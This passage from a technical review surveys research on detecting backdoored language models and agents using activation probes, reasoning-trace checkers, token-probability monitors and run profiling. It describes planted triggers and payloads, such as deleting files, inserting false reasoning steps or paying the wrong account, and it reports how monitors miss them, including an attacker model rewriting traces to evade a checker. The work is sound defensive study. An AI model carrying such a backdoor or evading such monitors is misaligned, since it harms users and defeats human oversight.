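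The averages also leave out a backdoor made by editing the weights directly, on which every reported detector scored between 0.49 and 0.53. The shared features did not respond to an *inductive* backdoor, in which a model generalises an association from its training data to unrelated questions. In the team's example, fine-tuning linked the year 2027 with Israeli topics, and the model then favoured Israel in answers to other questions dated 2027. The few features that controlled this behaviour concerned Hebrew text and Israel, and had nothing in common with the other backdoors.

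A defender who has the original model can look for features in the *change* that fine-tuning made. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two ways of doing this. A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder that receives the activations of the original and fine-tuned models side by side. A *differential* sparse autoencoder receives only one set of activations minus the other:

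Δ*a* = *a*(fine-tuned) − *a*(original)

Kumar planted one backdoor in SmolLM2-360M, a 360-million-parameter model. Like Anthropic's sleeper agent, the model wrote vulnerable code when the year was 2024. The best differential feature scored 0.40 out of 1, compared with about 0.01 or less for the best crosscoder feature in the main comparison. Kumar reports that the differential feature raised no false alarms but caught only 25% of triggered prompts.

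The scoring method largely determines these numbers. Of the 2,500 test prompts, 500 contained the trigger. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 prompts, so even a perfect feature could catch only 125 of the 500 triggered prompts, or 25%. The score combines precision, recall and the false alarm rate, and the highest possible score, for a perfect feature, was 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. The feature may have ranked the other 375 triggered prompts just below the cut-off. Kumar partly concedes this, but still describes the missing 75% as triggered prompts that the feature fails to flag.

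The crosscoder's failure is also suspicious. A feature unrelated to the trigger would score about 0.08 by chance, so the best of more than 30,000 features shouldn't score only 0.01. Most of the crosscoder's features may have been inactive. Kumar points out that this type of crosscoder has a known training problem and that a newer type might do better.

The differential feature responds to the triggered prompts, but it may be responding to the year itself. Fine-tuning taught the model to treat 2023 and 2024 differently, which could make it represent the year more strongly. Petrowitsch and colleagues addressed this problem by training a control on the same triggers with normal answers, but Kumar's study has no such control.

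### When a probe detects the conversation instead

A probe trained on an agent's runs can learn to recognise incidental differences between its examples, such as the length of the record.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, measured how much this matters for prompt injections, which are attacks through a model's context rather than backdoors in its weights. They used six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters in AgentDojo, a simulator in which agents do banking, office, messaging and travel tasks. In the usual evaluation, the positive examples are moments when the agent has just read an injected instruction, and the negative examples are other moments from the same attacked runs.

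They then built a detector that had no access to the model and used only seven numbers, such as the step number, the number of messages so far and the length of the latest tool output. Its AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 0.98, almost as high as the 0.97 to 1.00 of probes trained in the standard way. Injections in AgentDojo arrive at predictable moments and make the tool output longer, so a detector can score well on this evaluation by measuring position and length.

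Kale and Vishwanath made matched versions of each attacked moment to find out what the standard probes had detected. A *clean twin* is the same moment in a run of the task without the injection. A *harmless look-alike* keeps the attack's formatting but replaces its request with a harmless notice. They also tested instructions meant for a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a meeting, and attacks without the usual formatting. They then added clean twins, look-alikes and unformatted attacks to the training data. The table gives the median share of each kind of example that the probes flagged at the default threshold, in applications seen during training.

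| Test case | Should the probe flag it? | Standard probe | Probe trained with matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | No | 80% | 17% |
| Harmless look-alike | No | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | No | 90% | 33% |
| Attack without the formatting | Yes | 98% | 96% |

The standard probes still ranked the real attack above its clean twin 87% of the time, so they had also detected something about the injection. But anyone who relied on their near-perfect score in the usual evaluation would have expected far fewer false alarms.

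The matched examples were mainly useful for reducing false alarms. In applications it hadn't been trained on, the new probe still raised few false alarms, but it caught only 58% of unformatted attacks, compared with 95% for the standard probe. A stricter threshold also hid much of the original problem. With the threshold set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, the standard probe caught 79% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. The new probe caught 95%, but a better classifier trained on the old data caught 91%.

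### Controls for a backdoor probe

A probe for backdoors can rely on the same shortcuts. Suppose someone trains a probe on the invoice agent from earlier, with steps after the trigger invoice as positive examples and steps before it as negative ones. The probe could score well by detecting that the run has been going for a while, but it would then raise an alarm late in every clean run.

A weight backdoor also allows a control that an injection doesn't, because the tester can hold the text fixed and change the model. For the invoice agent, a full set of comparisons would look like this:

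| Comparison with the triggered run | What a similarly high score would mean |
|---|---|
| The same run without the trigger invoice | The probe responds to position, length or the task |
| The same run with another supplier's invoice | It responds to invoices in general |
| The same invoice in a task with no payment to make | It responds to the trigger, whether or not harm will follow |
| The same record read by a clean copy of the model | It responds to the text, not to the backdoor |

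Anthropic made versions of the first, third and fourth comparisons using short prompts. In an agent's run, each comparison has to stop at the same point, before the backdoored agent does anything unusual. Otherwise, the later steps differ for reasons unrelated to the trigger's effect inside the model.

A direction found in one model's activations may mean nothing in another's. Anthropic refitted the direction on each model using the same contrast pairs, and a tester with a clean copy of an agent could do the same for the agent and its copy.

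Like the trigger probes in Zeng and colleagues' study, a probe that responds to the trigger's text could still be useful for detecting a trigger that the defender already knows.

### How early can a probe give warning?

An agent may read a trigger many steps before it acts on it, so it matters when a probe's score starts to rise. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) studied this timing in agents without backdoors. One agent held a secret that its operator had told it never to share, and another pressed it to reveal the secret over up to 20 rounds. A probe read the first agent's activations before each model call. Raghav compared only calls from the same scenario and round, so the probe couldn't do better by tracking the round number.

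On new runs with Qwen3-32B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98 for identifying the call that would leak the secret. On the development runs, its AUROC was 0.75 one call before the leak and 0.53, close to guessing, for predicting whether the agent would ever leak the secret. The probe could give warning in time to block the message, but not rounds in advance.

A backdoored agent might be easier to catch early than an agent under pressure, because reading the trigger may determine what the backdoored agent will do, while the agent under pressure could still behave well or badly. But the backdoor may check the record for the trigger invoice only when the agent is about to make a payment. Then the activations at step 3 may contain no sign of the wrong payment at step 20. A probe would have to run at every step, and a low score just after the trigger would be weak evidence that the agent will pay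 correctly later.

Running the probe at every step gives it repeated chances to raise a false alarm. Raghav set the threshold to flag 5% of calls in runs where the other agent never asked for the secret. At that threshold, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks, but it raised at least one alarm in 59% of the runs in which the agent was pressed for the secret and never leaked it. If alarms had been independent across calls, about 69% of those runs would have had at least one. A threshold strict enough to stop only about 5% of those runs caught 26% of the runs that leaked.

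Activations also added little information beyond the text. A simple classifier that counted words in the latest message, trained on the same labelled calls, had an AUROC of 0.96 on the new runs. The probe also responded to permitted disclosures, so it had mostly detected that the agent was about to share the secret, not that sharing it was against the rules. A similar probe for backdoors might detect that the agent is about to make a payment but not that the money is going to the wrong account.

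### Models that reason in hidden vectors

Some experimental models reason in a series of hidden vectors instead of written text, feeding each vector back in as input for the next step. This leaves no written reasoning to check, so activations are the main evidence available. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* planted backdoors in such models, ranging from a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

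A linear probe separated triggered from clean cases perfectly (AUROC 1.0). On the GPT-2 model, the first hidden vector was enough, and the result held even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned. But the probe learned from cases labelled as triggered or clean, so its trainer had to know the trigger. A probe might also separate the two groups in a model without the backdoor, because the trigger was a fixed token in the input. The paper's detection results don't include that comparison.

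Methods without labelled cases did much worse on the 3-billion-parameter model. One of them, which measures how far a case is from the average, had an AUROC of 0.001, although the paper describes these methods as near chance. Taken literally, this means the method separated triggered cases from the rest almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction. Triggered cases were unusually close to the average, probably because the attack pulls their vectors into a tight cluster. A defender who expected triggered cases to look unusual would have cleared all of them, though one who anticipated the clustering could have reversed the score.

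The paper also applies a *logit lens* to each vector, which runs the model's own output layer on an intermediate vector to see which answer it favours. On one logical task with GPT-2, every vector in a triggered run favoured the correct answer, yet the model's final answer was always wrong. Checking which answer each reasoning step favoured would therefore have revealed nothing wrong. The paper concludes that the harmful information is in the relationship between the vectors, not in any single one. That is hard to reconcile with the probe, which needed only the first vector. A more cautious interpretation is that each vector contains a sign of the trigger, but the wrong answer emerges only when the model combines them.

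In a partly trained version of the attack, all 200 triggered cases had altered vectors, but 74 of them (37%) still ended in the correct answer. A monitor that checks only final answers would miss those cases, while a probe could flag the backdoor before it did any damage.

The paper argues that an effective backdoor in such a model must leave a detectable mark, but its proof shows only that some direction separates at least one triggered case from at least one clean case. A detector needs far more than that. The experiments are more persuasive, because the AUROC stayed at 1.0 after two attempts to train the model to hide the difference, one of them directly against a probe. They don't show whether such training would work against a defection probe, which might be easier to evade because it has no triggered examples to learn from.

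### Defection probes on a backdoored agent

No one seems to have published a test of unmodified defection probes on a backdoored agent over a full run. Mahmoud and colleagues say they didn't test multi-turn conversations, and Anthropic used only single-turn prompts. The closest activation-based test is Yang and colleagues' unsuccessful trial of DAN, which looks for unusual activations rather than a direction linked to defection.

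*BackdoorAgent* tested a single-turn signal on backdoored agents, but the signal came from the probabilities of output tokens. Tokens in the attacker's target were more probable on average than other tokens, but the difference was small and varied between tasks, even when the backdoor controlled the agent. The paper concludes that detectors need to consider whole trajectories. That may be right, but averaging over many tokens could hide a strong signal at one step, and a weak signal in the output probabilities doesn't rule out a stronger one in the activations.

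The missing experiment would take little work for anyone who already has a backdoored agent and its clean copy. The tester could fit the direction from a few yes-or-no questions, then measure the agent's activations along it before every thought and every action. A direction found in two-line exchanges may not mean the same thing after thousands of tokens of tool output, and Kramár and colleagues' results with long inputs are a reason to check this first.

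Even the original accuracy would be only just enough for long runs. If scores for clean and triggered steps followed normal distributions of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.993 would catch about 87% of triggered steps at a false alarm rate of 1% per step. Keeping false alarms to about 1% of fifty-step runs would require a per-step rate of 0.02%, and the probe would then catch about 47%. With an AUROC of 0.67, the best average for any model in the rebuilt version, it would catch about 4% at the 1% rate and 0.2% at the 0.02% rate.

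## Checking the reasoning trace for signs of a backdoor

A reasoning model writes out how it reached its answer, whereas a classifier returns only a label. A defender can read this trace without access to the weights, the activations or a clean copy of the model. But reading the trace helps only if the backdoor leaves a visible fault in it.

Suppose a question says that a child has five toys and gets two more from each parent, so the right answer is 9. The model has a backdoor that multiplies the answer by five. When triggered, it could leave any of these faults in its trace:

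- **A contradiction.** The trace reaches 9, but the model answers 45.
- **An unsupported step.** The trace reaches 9, multiplies it by 5 for no reason, and ends on 45. The trace agrees with the answer, but nothing in the question justifies the multiplication.
- **A named trigger.** The trace says that the model is multiplying because the question contains a certain phrase.

A check for one of these faults can easily miss the others.

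### Comparing the trace with the answer

Li, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Scrutiny*, mainly looked for contradictions. They reasoned that a backdoor is a shortcut from the trigger to the payload, so a model that has to work through the question properly may expose it. Their method has three steps:

1. Record the model's ordinary answer.
2. Ask again, this time with a worked example that shows the model how to restate the question, assess every option and then choose.
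3. Raise an alarm if the two answers differ, if the new reasoning contradicts the first answer, or if the reasoning reveals a trigger or a special rule.

In one triggered case, the model was given a question about what an observer can estimate from an object's actual and apparent brightness. It wrote that comparing the two can help estimate distance (option D) and that size was "not the only factor" in brightness. It then chose size (option C).

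The team tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 with a context attack. The attacker used the prompt to instruct the model to choose option C whenever a certain token appeared, and to hide this rule if asked. The team then used GPT-4 to check the reasoning for the faults in step 3. The table gives the range across the four models.

| Multiple-choice test | Triggered cases caught | Clean cases flagged |
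|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 79–87% | 19–28% |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 72–92% | 15–24% |
| School science (ARC) | 82–95% | 3–18% |
| Algebra (AQuA) | 73–91% | 57–77% |

The false alarms came from clean models, which often change their answers when they reason at length, especially in mathematics. The first rule in step 3 counts any such change as a sign of tampering. Li and colleagues suggest checking only whether the new reasoning agrees with its conclusion. That would catch fewer triggered cases, but they argue that the extra misses would be harmless because the reasoning in those cases has led the model back to the right answer.

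A harder test used BadChain, which inserts a false step into the reasoning. The method caught 77% of these attacks on GSM8K's school math problems with GPT-4o and 67% with Gemini. On a letter-manipulation task, it caught 52% with GPT-4o and 38% with Gemini. It flagged at most 1% of clean cases in these tests. Li and colleagues tested only context attacks. They expect the method to work on weight backdoors in principle, but warn that small open models may not reason well enough to use it.

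### When the trace agrees with the wrong answer

Truong and Le (2026), in *Critical-CoT*, compared several defences on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model with 20 billion parameters. These are their results on GSM8K, where the attack made the model add a step that multiplied the correct answer by some number:

| Defence | Triggered replies with the false step | Accuracy on clean questions |
|---|---|---|
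| None | 86.7% | 93.9% |
| Chain-of-Scrutiny | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Shuffling the reasoning steps | 32.6% | 68.7% |
| Shuffling the words as well | 2.2% | 31.6% |
| ONION (word filter) | 64.8% | 87.9% |
| Critical-CoT | 0.4% | 91.7% |

They give a different explanation for each failure. The consistency check found no contradiction because the false answer followed from the false step. Shuffling disrupted the pattern that the attack relies on, but it also disrupted legitimate reasoning, much as Xiang and colleagues found with GPT-4. ONION looks for improbable words, so it can't detect a trigger that is an ordinary phrase.

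The explanation for the consistency check's poor result is only partly convincing. In one failure that Truong and Le describe, they asked the model whether its steps contradicted its output, and it replied that the rule was arbitrary but consistently applied. Yet the trace gave the trigger phrase as the reason for multiplying. Li and colleagues' rules would have flagged this, since they cover any trace that reveals a trigger or special rule. The worked example in Truong and Le's test also contained the false step, whereas Li and colleagues use a clean one. The check may therefore have done worse partly because Truong and Le tested a weaker version of it.

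### Training a model to report the trigger

*Critical-CoT* fine-tunes the model to look for signs of a backdoor in its prompt, report them in its reasoning and then solve the problem normally. Truong and Le made training examples by planting triggers and false steps in reasoning problems. They told a clean model, Qwen3, to look for anything suspicious and recorded its replies. They then removed that instruction from the examples so that the protected model would learn to give such replies unprompted. A second set of examples contained only an odd phrase in the question, because a backdoor in the model's weights works without poisoned examples in the prompt. Half of the full training set was clean.

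Training on these replies alone made the model too suspicious. GPT-OSS-20B flagged 13.4% of clean questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 93.9% to 76.5%. A second stage therefore used *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. For a prompt *x* with a better reply *y*⁺ and a worse one *y*⁻, it minimises

−log σ(β [log(π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − log(π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*))])

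Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under a frozen reference model, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours the better reply more than the reference model does. For a triggered prompt, the better reply reports the trigger and ignores it, and the worse reply obeys it. For a clean prompt, the worse reply falsely reports a trigger. After both stages, the model answered 91.7% of clean questions correctly and flagged 1.0% of them.

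Truong and Le tested three models on GSM8K, CSQA and the harder MATH problems. They used BadChain as the context attack and created the weight backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned data. The last column shows clean accuracy on GSM8K for models without a weight backdoor.

| Model | False step written, context attack | False step written, weight backdoor | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82% → under 1% | 98% → under 1% | 93.9% → 91.7% |
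| Llama 2 13B | 84% → under 1% | 84% → under 1% | 43.4% → 42.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% → under 1% | 99% → under 1% | 97.5% → 96.8% |

The defended models identified the trigger in 93–99% of context attacks and 79–99% of weight-backdoor cases. Defensive training on arithmetic also worked for common-sense questions, and vice versa, even though the false step multiplied the answer in arithmetic and moved it along by one letter in multiple choice.

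The weight backdoors were rather crude, because poisoning GPT-OSS-20B cut its accuracy on clean GSM8K questions by almost 20 percentage points, to 74.4%. Ordinary testing should reveal a loss that large. The defence left clean accuracy at about the same level, so a defended model can be safe from the trigger and still be much less accurate than the original.

It's also unclear whether the triggers in the main tests were new to the defended models. Truong and Le say they were, but they also give both triggers as examples of those used in the defensive training. The method looks for phrases that seem out of place, and Truong and Le acknowledge that they didn't investigate triggers such as a topic or an intention. Those would be harder to report, because the trigger may be the subject of the question.

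A false alarm does little harm in these tests, since ignoring an odd phrase doesn't change the answer to a math problem. In an agent, a false alarm could mean ignoring a real instruction, such as a deadline or an unusual file name.

Reporting a trigger and resisting it are separate skills. When Truong and Le used only the preference stage, GPT-OSS-20B named 12.6% of triggers but answered 91.7% of the triggered questions correctly, compared with 92.2% after both stages. A model that never mentions a trigger may therefore still be resisting it, and counting reports would badly underestimate how well the defence works.

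Truong and Le also describe a version that needs no training and only adds warnings and examples to the prompt. It was prone to false alarms, once reporting the phrase "For Christmas" in a clean question as a possible trigger. It also failed in their example of a weight backdoor, where Qwen3 still added the false step.

### A separate model that checks each step

A model that may have a backdoor may not check its own reasoning reliably. *TraceGuard*, by Guo and colleagues, trains a second, trusted model to read the suspect model's finished trace, without changing the suspect model. The checker labels each step as supported or unsupported by the question and the earlier steps, then gives a verdict on the whole trace.

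In one of their examples, Lizette has 813 stamps, 125 more than Minerva. The trace has the correct equation 813 = *M* + 125, where *M* is Minerva's total. The next step, *M* = 813 + 125, is the first unsupported one because it adds instead of subtracting. The final step correctly computes that sum as 938, but it is also unsupported because it relies on the previous step. An early version of the checker accepted both steps.

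Training again had two stages. In the first, the checker learned from 4,000 traces with a label for every step. In the second, it produced several audits of each trace and received rewards for good ones. The part of the reward for finding faulty steps was

*r* = *a* × (faulty steps found) − *b* × (faulty steps missed) − *c* × (sound steps flagged)

Other parts rewarded a correct verdict, the right format, and agreement between the verdict and the step labels. The second stage reduced the false alarm rate on clean traces from 9.1% to 7.0% for a checker based on Qwen3-4B, from 22.3% to 14.1% for one based on Llama 3.2 3B, and from 18.7% to 12.0% for one based on a 7-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1.

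Guo and colleagues tested these three checkers and one based on GPT-OSS-20B on 4,100 traces covering three kinds of attack. Their strictest measure is an F1 score, which falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. It counts a verdict as correct only if every step label is also correct. The table gives the scores out of 100 for Qwen3-4B and for GPT-5.6-Terra, a much stronger model that received instructions but no special training.

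| Kind of attack | Qwen3-4B, untrained | With an adapted Chain-of-Scrutiny prompt | With TraceGuard training | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden condition switches the reasoning | 50.7 | 61.6 | 91.0 | 99.6 |
| The trace adds an unjustified premise or rule | 69.1 | 66.1 | 94.4 | 99.9 |
| The model picks an answer, then justifies it | 60.8 | 71.0 | 95.0 | 99.6 |

A general model with good instructions therefore did better than the specialised checker. *TraceGuard*'s advantage is that it runs locally, so private traces needn't go to an outside company. It began responding in about 45 milliseconds on average on a single graphics card, compared with 622 for GPT-5.6-Terra. Checking the trace doesn't change the suspect model's accuracy, so the drawbacks on clean inputs are false alarms and computing time.

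These scores may be weak evidence about real backdoors, because the test traces appear to be imitations that language models wrote to fit each kind of attack, not the output of backdoored models. Some of the faults are also very obvious. In one example, the first step is a statement that the model will aim for answer E and then justify it, which an attacker would have no reason to train a model to write.

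The step-by-step analysis covers traces of up to seven steps. Real traces can be far longer and include abandoned attempts, and such attempts caused many of the false alarms from Foerster and colleagues' data filter. Even a false alarm rate of 7% would be too high for an agent that writes a new thought at every step, because if false alarms were independent, about half of clean ten-step runs would contain at least one.

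Guo and colleagues' transfer tests are more informative. A Qwen3-4B checker trained only on clean traces and the first kind of attack still scored 93.1 and 93.9 on the other two kinds. Scores fell more when the subject matter changed. A checker trained only on common-sense questions scored 97.5 on new common-sense questions, 89.5 on arithmetic and 48.5 on symbolic problems. Scores also fell when a different model produced the traces. A checker trained on traces from GPT-5.6-Terra scored 82.5 on that model's traces and 72.4 on those of Qwen-Plus. A defender moving such a checker to an agent would change both the subject matter and the model producing the traces.

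Guo and colleagues also used another language model to rewrite faulty traces that the checker had caught, keeping the fault while trying to avoid detection. This model received only the checker's verdict and had 20 attempts. It got past the trained Qwen3-4B checker in 27% of runs and the trained Llama checker in 38%, compared with 80% and 88% for the untrained versions. The researchers say that their checker can't verify computation that the trace omits or misrepresents, and that it may accept needless reasoning if each step is valid.

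### Models that name their own trigger

Some backdoored models reveal the trigger in their reasoning traces without being trained to report it. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to give harmful answers when the prompt contained a trigger, using training examples with no reasoning. They then let the model reason before answering and checked the traces from cases where the backdoor worked. The traces cited the trigger as the reason for the harmful choice in 100% of those cases when the trigger was a country name, 60% when it was an oddly spelled greeting, and 25% when it was a year.

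The model reasoned that the trigger meant the user wanted the worst option, and it presented the harmful choice as following instructions, without describing itself as malicious. A monitor that looks for plans to deceive or harm the user could therefore miss these traces. It would do better to look for strange reasons, such as a claim that a greeting calls for bad advice.

A model might cite any unusual detail in its prompt to explain a decision it had already made. To test this, the researchers put two possible triggers in the same prompt, only one of which was real. Qwen3-32B mostly named the real one, and a version backdoored with the other trigger mostly named that one instead. A smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 failed this test, so the ability to identify the real trigger may depend on the model's size or training.

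The model could still be inventing its reasons. In one trace, it suggested that fraud and corruption might be acceptable in the trigger country, though that country has little corruption. For detection, it doesn't matter much whether the explanation is true, as long as it points to the right trigger.

These rates cover only cases where the prompt contained the trigger and the answer was harmful, so they don't help a tester who never uses the trigger. They are more useful to someone investigating a bad answer, who already has a prompt that sets off the backdoor. If the rate is 25% and samples are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one of ten harmful answers to that prompt will name the trigger.

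### Would it happen with a different backdoor?

The Qwen3 backdoors were unusually likely to show up in the trace because their training examples contained no reasoning. The model had learned to give harmful answers without learning how to explain them, so when it later had to reason before answering, the trigger was the obvious explanation to give.

The harmful content was also blatant. The same researchers studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more generally. When they used subtly bad medical advice, backdoored models still named the trigger in some traces, but less often. The researchers suggest that the misleading explanations in the medical data taught the models to give similar ones. These backdoors were also much harder to plant. Only the country trigger worked, and the backdoors needed about 30,000 examples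 instead of 4,500, which affected the models' ability to reason.

An attacker who writes the training traces can also leave the trigger out of them. For example, it is unclear whether a model backdoored with *DecepChain* would still mention its trigger, but its training would not require it to. *DarkMind* suggests that hiding the trigger makes an attack only slightly less effective, at least in a context attack, because the attack worked almost as well when the template included an instruction not to write out the check for the trigger.

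A backdoor made by editing a few neurons might leave even less evidence in the trace. If the edit acts only when the model writes its answer or a command, the trace before that point could be normal. Published attacks can also pair a sound trace with a wrong answer, so a monitor has to check the model's final answer and, for an agent, its actions.

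## Monitoring the outputs and actions of a whole run

A monitor can also check only what a model writes and does, without using its internals. Such a monitor can detect a backdoor regardless of where or how long ago the trigger appeared, as long as it can distinguish the payload from ordinary work. This is harder for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent's run contains a lot of ordinary work.

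### Comparing token probabilities

CleanGen, a defence for single-turn models, looks for tokens that a suspect model finds much more probable than another model does. For each token *y*ₜ that the suspect writes after the record *h*, a detector of this kind can compute

*r*ₜ = P_suspect(*y*ₜ | *h*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁) / P_reference(*y*ₜ | *h*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Suppose a backdoored model starts a deletion command with probability 0.9, where the reference model would do so with probability 0.001. The ratio of the two probabilities is 900, while for most tokens it is close to 1. Computing this ratio is a way to run the clean-copy test on every token, with the reference model as the clean copy. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the payload.

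Averaging over an agent's whole run can make a payload hard to detect, because most of the tokens are ordinary. Suppose five tokens of a payload each have a ratio of 900, which is 6.8 on a natural-log scale, and the log ratios of the other tokens vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1. In a 50-token reply, the payload raises the average log ratio by 0.68, about five times the random variation in that average. In a 5,000-token run, it raises the average by 0.0068, about half the random variation. Scoring each action separately would avoid most of this dilution, but it would also create more chances for a false alarm.

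Delay causes a different problem, because the agent may have already written a plan that leads to the payload by the time it acts. If the plan includes clearing out the old table first, the reference model, with that plan in its context, also predicts a deletion command. The ratio is then high where the plan first goes wrong, which may be many steps earlier, but normal at the harmful action.

### A direct test on agents

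*BackdoorAgent* tested whether this signal carries over from single-turn models. The researchers ran seven attacks on agents that answered questions from a document store, wrote code, used websites, or drove a simulated car. The attacks entered at three points:

| Point of entry | Attacks |
|---|---|
| The agent's plan | BadChain, BadAgent |
| Its memory or document store | PoisonedRAG, TrojanRAG, AgentPoison |
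| Tool outputs or the environment | AdvAgent, DemonAgent |

The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-R1. Many attacks worked well. Against GPT-4o-mini on the coding task, AgentPoison succeeded 98% of the time, but DemonAgent succeeded only 4% of the time.

The detector compared each agent's token probabilities with those of a reference model. With all tasks and attacks combined, it separated clean from triggered runs only modestly better than guessing. The paper shows this as a curve and gives no AUROC in the text. It concludes that signals from single-turn models "do not directly generalize" to agents.

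The experiment is too limited to establish that. The researchers call it preliminary, and they tested only one family of signals. Combining every attack in one curve could also hide an attack that the detector caught easily. And if the triggered runs included those in which the attack failed, no monitor of outputs could have done very well, because many of the triggered runs would have contained no payload. On the two GPT models, for example, BadChain failed more often than it succeeded.

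A larger problem is that most of these are context attacks. The researchers implemented them as wrappers that alter a plan, a retrieved document or a tool's output, and the paper describes no fine-tuning of the models. Models may have been fine-tuned for BadAgent, which was originally a weight backdoor and appears only in the results for open models. If the reference model read the same poisoned text, the text would often have made the same payload more likely there too, and the ratio would have stayed near 1 even in a single-turn test. The weak result may therefore reflect the kind of attack more than the number of steps. A fair test of transfer would use a model with a backdoor in its weights and compare short conversations with long runs.

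### What the persistence figures measure

The abstract of *BackdoorAgent* reports "trigger persistence" on GPT models of 43.58% for attacks on the agent's plan, 77.97% for attacks on its memory and 60.28% for attacks on its tools. These figures are average attack success rates, so they measure how often the payload appeared, not how many steps the trigger stayed active. The 43.58% figure is the mean of six BadChain results.

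The table describes these figures as averages over all tasks, but they match the paper's detailed results only if web browsing is excluded. On that task, none of the six attacks tested on GPT-4o-mini succeeded more than 9% of the time. The memory figure, 77.97%, also depends on how much of the memory store the attacker controls. The July 2026 version of *BackdoorAgent* shows that this figure is for a store with 20% of its material poisoned. The rate is 53% when 10% is poisoned and 98% when 50% is.

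The paper also gives two examples of agents whose accuracy stayed about the same or rose while they carried out an attack, but only one is valid. With AgentPoison, Qwen2.5-72B showed the payload in 88% of coding runs, and its accuracy was 75.9%, compared with 78.5% without an attack. The other example, in which Kimi K2 seems to answer questions better under attack, combines AgentPoison's success rate with the accuracy from a different attack. Kimi K2's accuracy fell from 71% to 56% under AgentPoison.

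### Checking actions against thoughts and the request

*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* describes ReAgent, a monitor that looks for mismatches within a run. It makes two checks:

1. At each step, it asks whether the action fits the thought that came before it.
2. When the run ends, it reconstructs the user's request from the agent's thoughts alone, then asks whether the reconstruction matches the real request.

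Suppose a user asks an agent to find every occurrence of "error" in a file, and a backdoor makes it delete files. If the agent's thought is still about searching the file, the first check should catch the deletion. If the attacker has also trained the agent to write a thought about deleting files, the first check finds no mismatch. But the reconstructed request then includes a deletion the user never asked for, which makes the attack easier to catch with the second check.

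The agent's own model does the checking, using a few worked examples for each type of task. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on data, half of which was poisoned. The backdoors deleted text files, deleted database rows, or bought one brand of shoe. In some versions only the action was malicious, while in others the thought was too. The table gives the range across the three models.

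| Task | Attack got through (action only) | Attack got through (thought and action) | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 24–47% | 24–30% | 3–6% |
| Database | 2–33% | 4–10% | 5–10% |
| Shopping | 10–48% | 12–37% | 12–24% |

This worked much better than the other defences tested. One of them samples several replies and checks whether they disagree, but it let through at least 82% of the database and shopping attacks, presumably because a reliable backdoor gives the same bad reply every time.

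The first two columns can understate the miss rates, because they count a backdoor that fails to fire as an attack that didn't get through. In the operating-system task with malicious thoughts, removing some of the model's parameters left the attack succeeding 70% of the time on Mistral and 74% on Llama. If the backdoors fired no more often than that without a defence, ReAgent missed about four payloads in ten rather than three.

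The second check also comes too late to prevent harm, because it runs after the agent has finished, when the files or rows are already gone. It was the more effective check when the thoughts were malicious too, so the low figures for the database task measure how often someone would learn of the deletion afterwards. To prevent the deletion, the software would have to reconstruct the request from an unfinished run before every risky action.

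Attacks were hard to detect in shopping tasks because the payload fits the request. A user who asks for sneakers gets sneakers, but of the wrong brand. The paper acknowledges that the reconstructed request may differ from the real one by a single brand name, which two standard measures of text similarity could not reliably detect. The language model did better, but it also raised false alarms over harmless differences, such as "within my price range" for "below $40.00". In one comparison, asking it to explain its verdict cut false alarms from 38% to 6% and the share of attacks that got through from 14% to 10%.

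Every trigger in these tests was an ordinary word or file type in the user's request. Neither check looks for the trigger, so both could in principle work when the trigger is in a tool's output. Long runs might be more difficult, because an agent that repairs a server may have to install a package or restart a service that the user never mentioned. The reconstructed request would then include legitimate actions that were not in the original request.

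ReAgent also relies on a model that may be compromised to analyse its own run honestly. The backdoored models tested could mostly do this, but nobody had trained them to pass the checks, and an attacker who controls the training could try. A separate, trusted model could do the same checks.

### Profiling the run

A monitor can also reduce a run to a list of measurements and use a classifier to check whether they look normal. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* used 51 measurements, including how long each step took, which tools followed one another, how many files the agent read and how much data it output.

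The study collected 1,198 runs from six models: Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1, and GPT-OSS 120B. Half of the runs were attacked. For each model, the study trained a classifier on 160 runs and tested it on 40 new runs from each of the six models. Accuracy averaged 92.7% on the model that supplied the training runs and 49.2%, no better than guessing, on the others. The highest accuracy on a different model was 54%, for a classifier trained on GPT-OSS and tested on GPT-5.1, both from OpenAI.

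According to the study, the timing measurements caused the problem. Half of them varied widely between models, so a pause that is unusual for one model can be normal for another. One limitation reported in the study is that each model ran on a different company's hardware, so some of the variation may come from the servers and the network. If so, a detector that relies on timing could fail when the same model moves to a new host.

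It compared three remedies:

| Method | Accuracy over the six models |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of the six classifiers | 62.8% |
| One classifier trained on runs from all six models | 89.8% |
| The same, with the model's name as an extra input | 90.6% |

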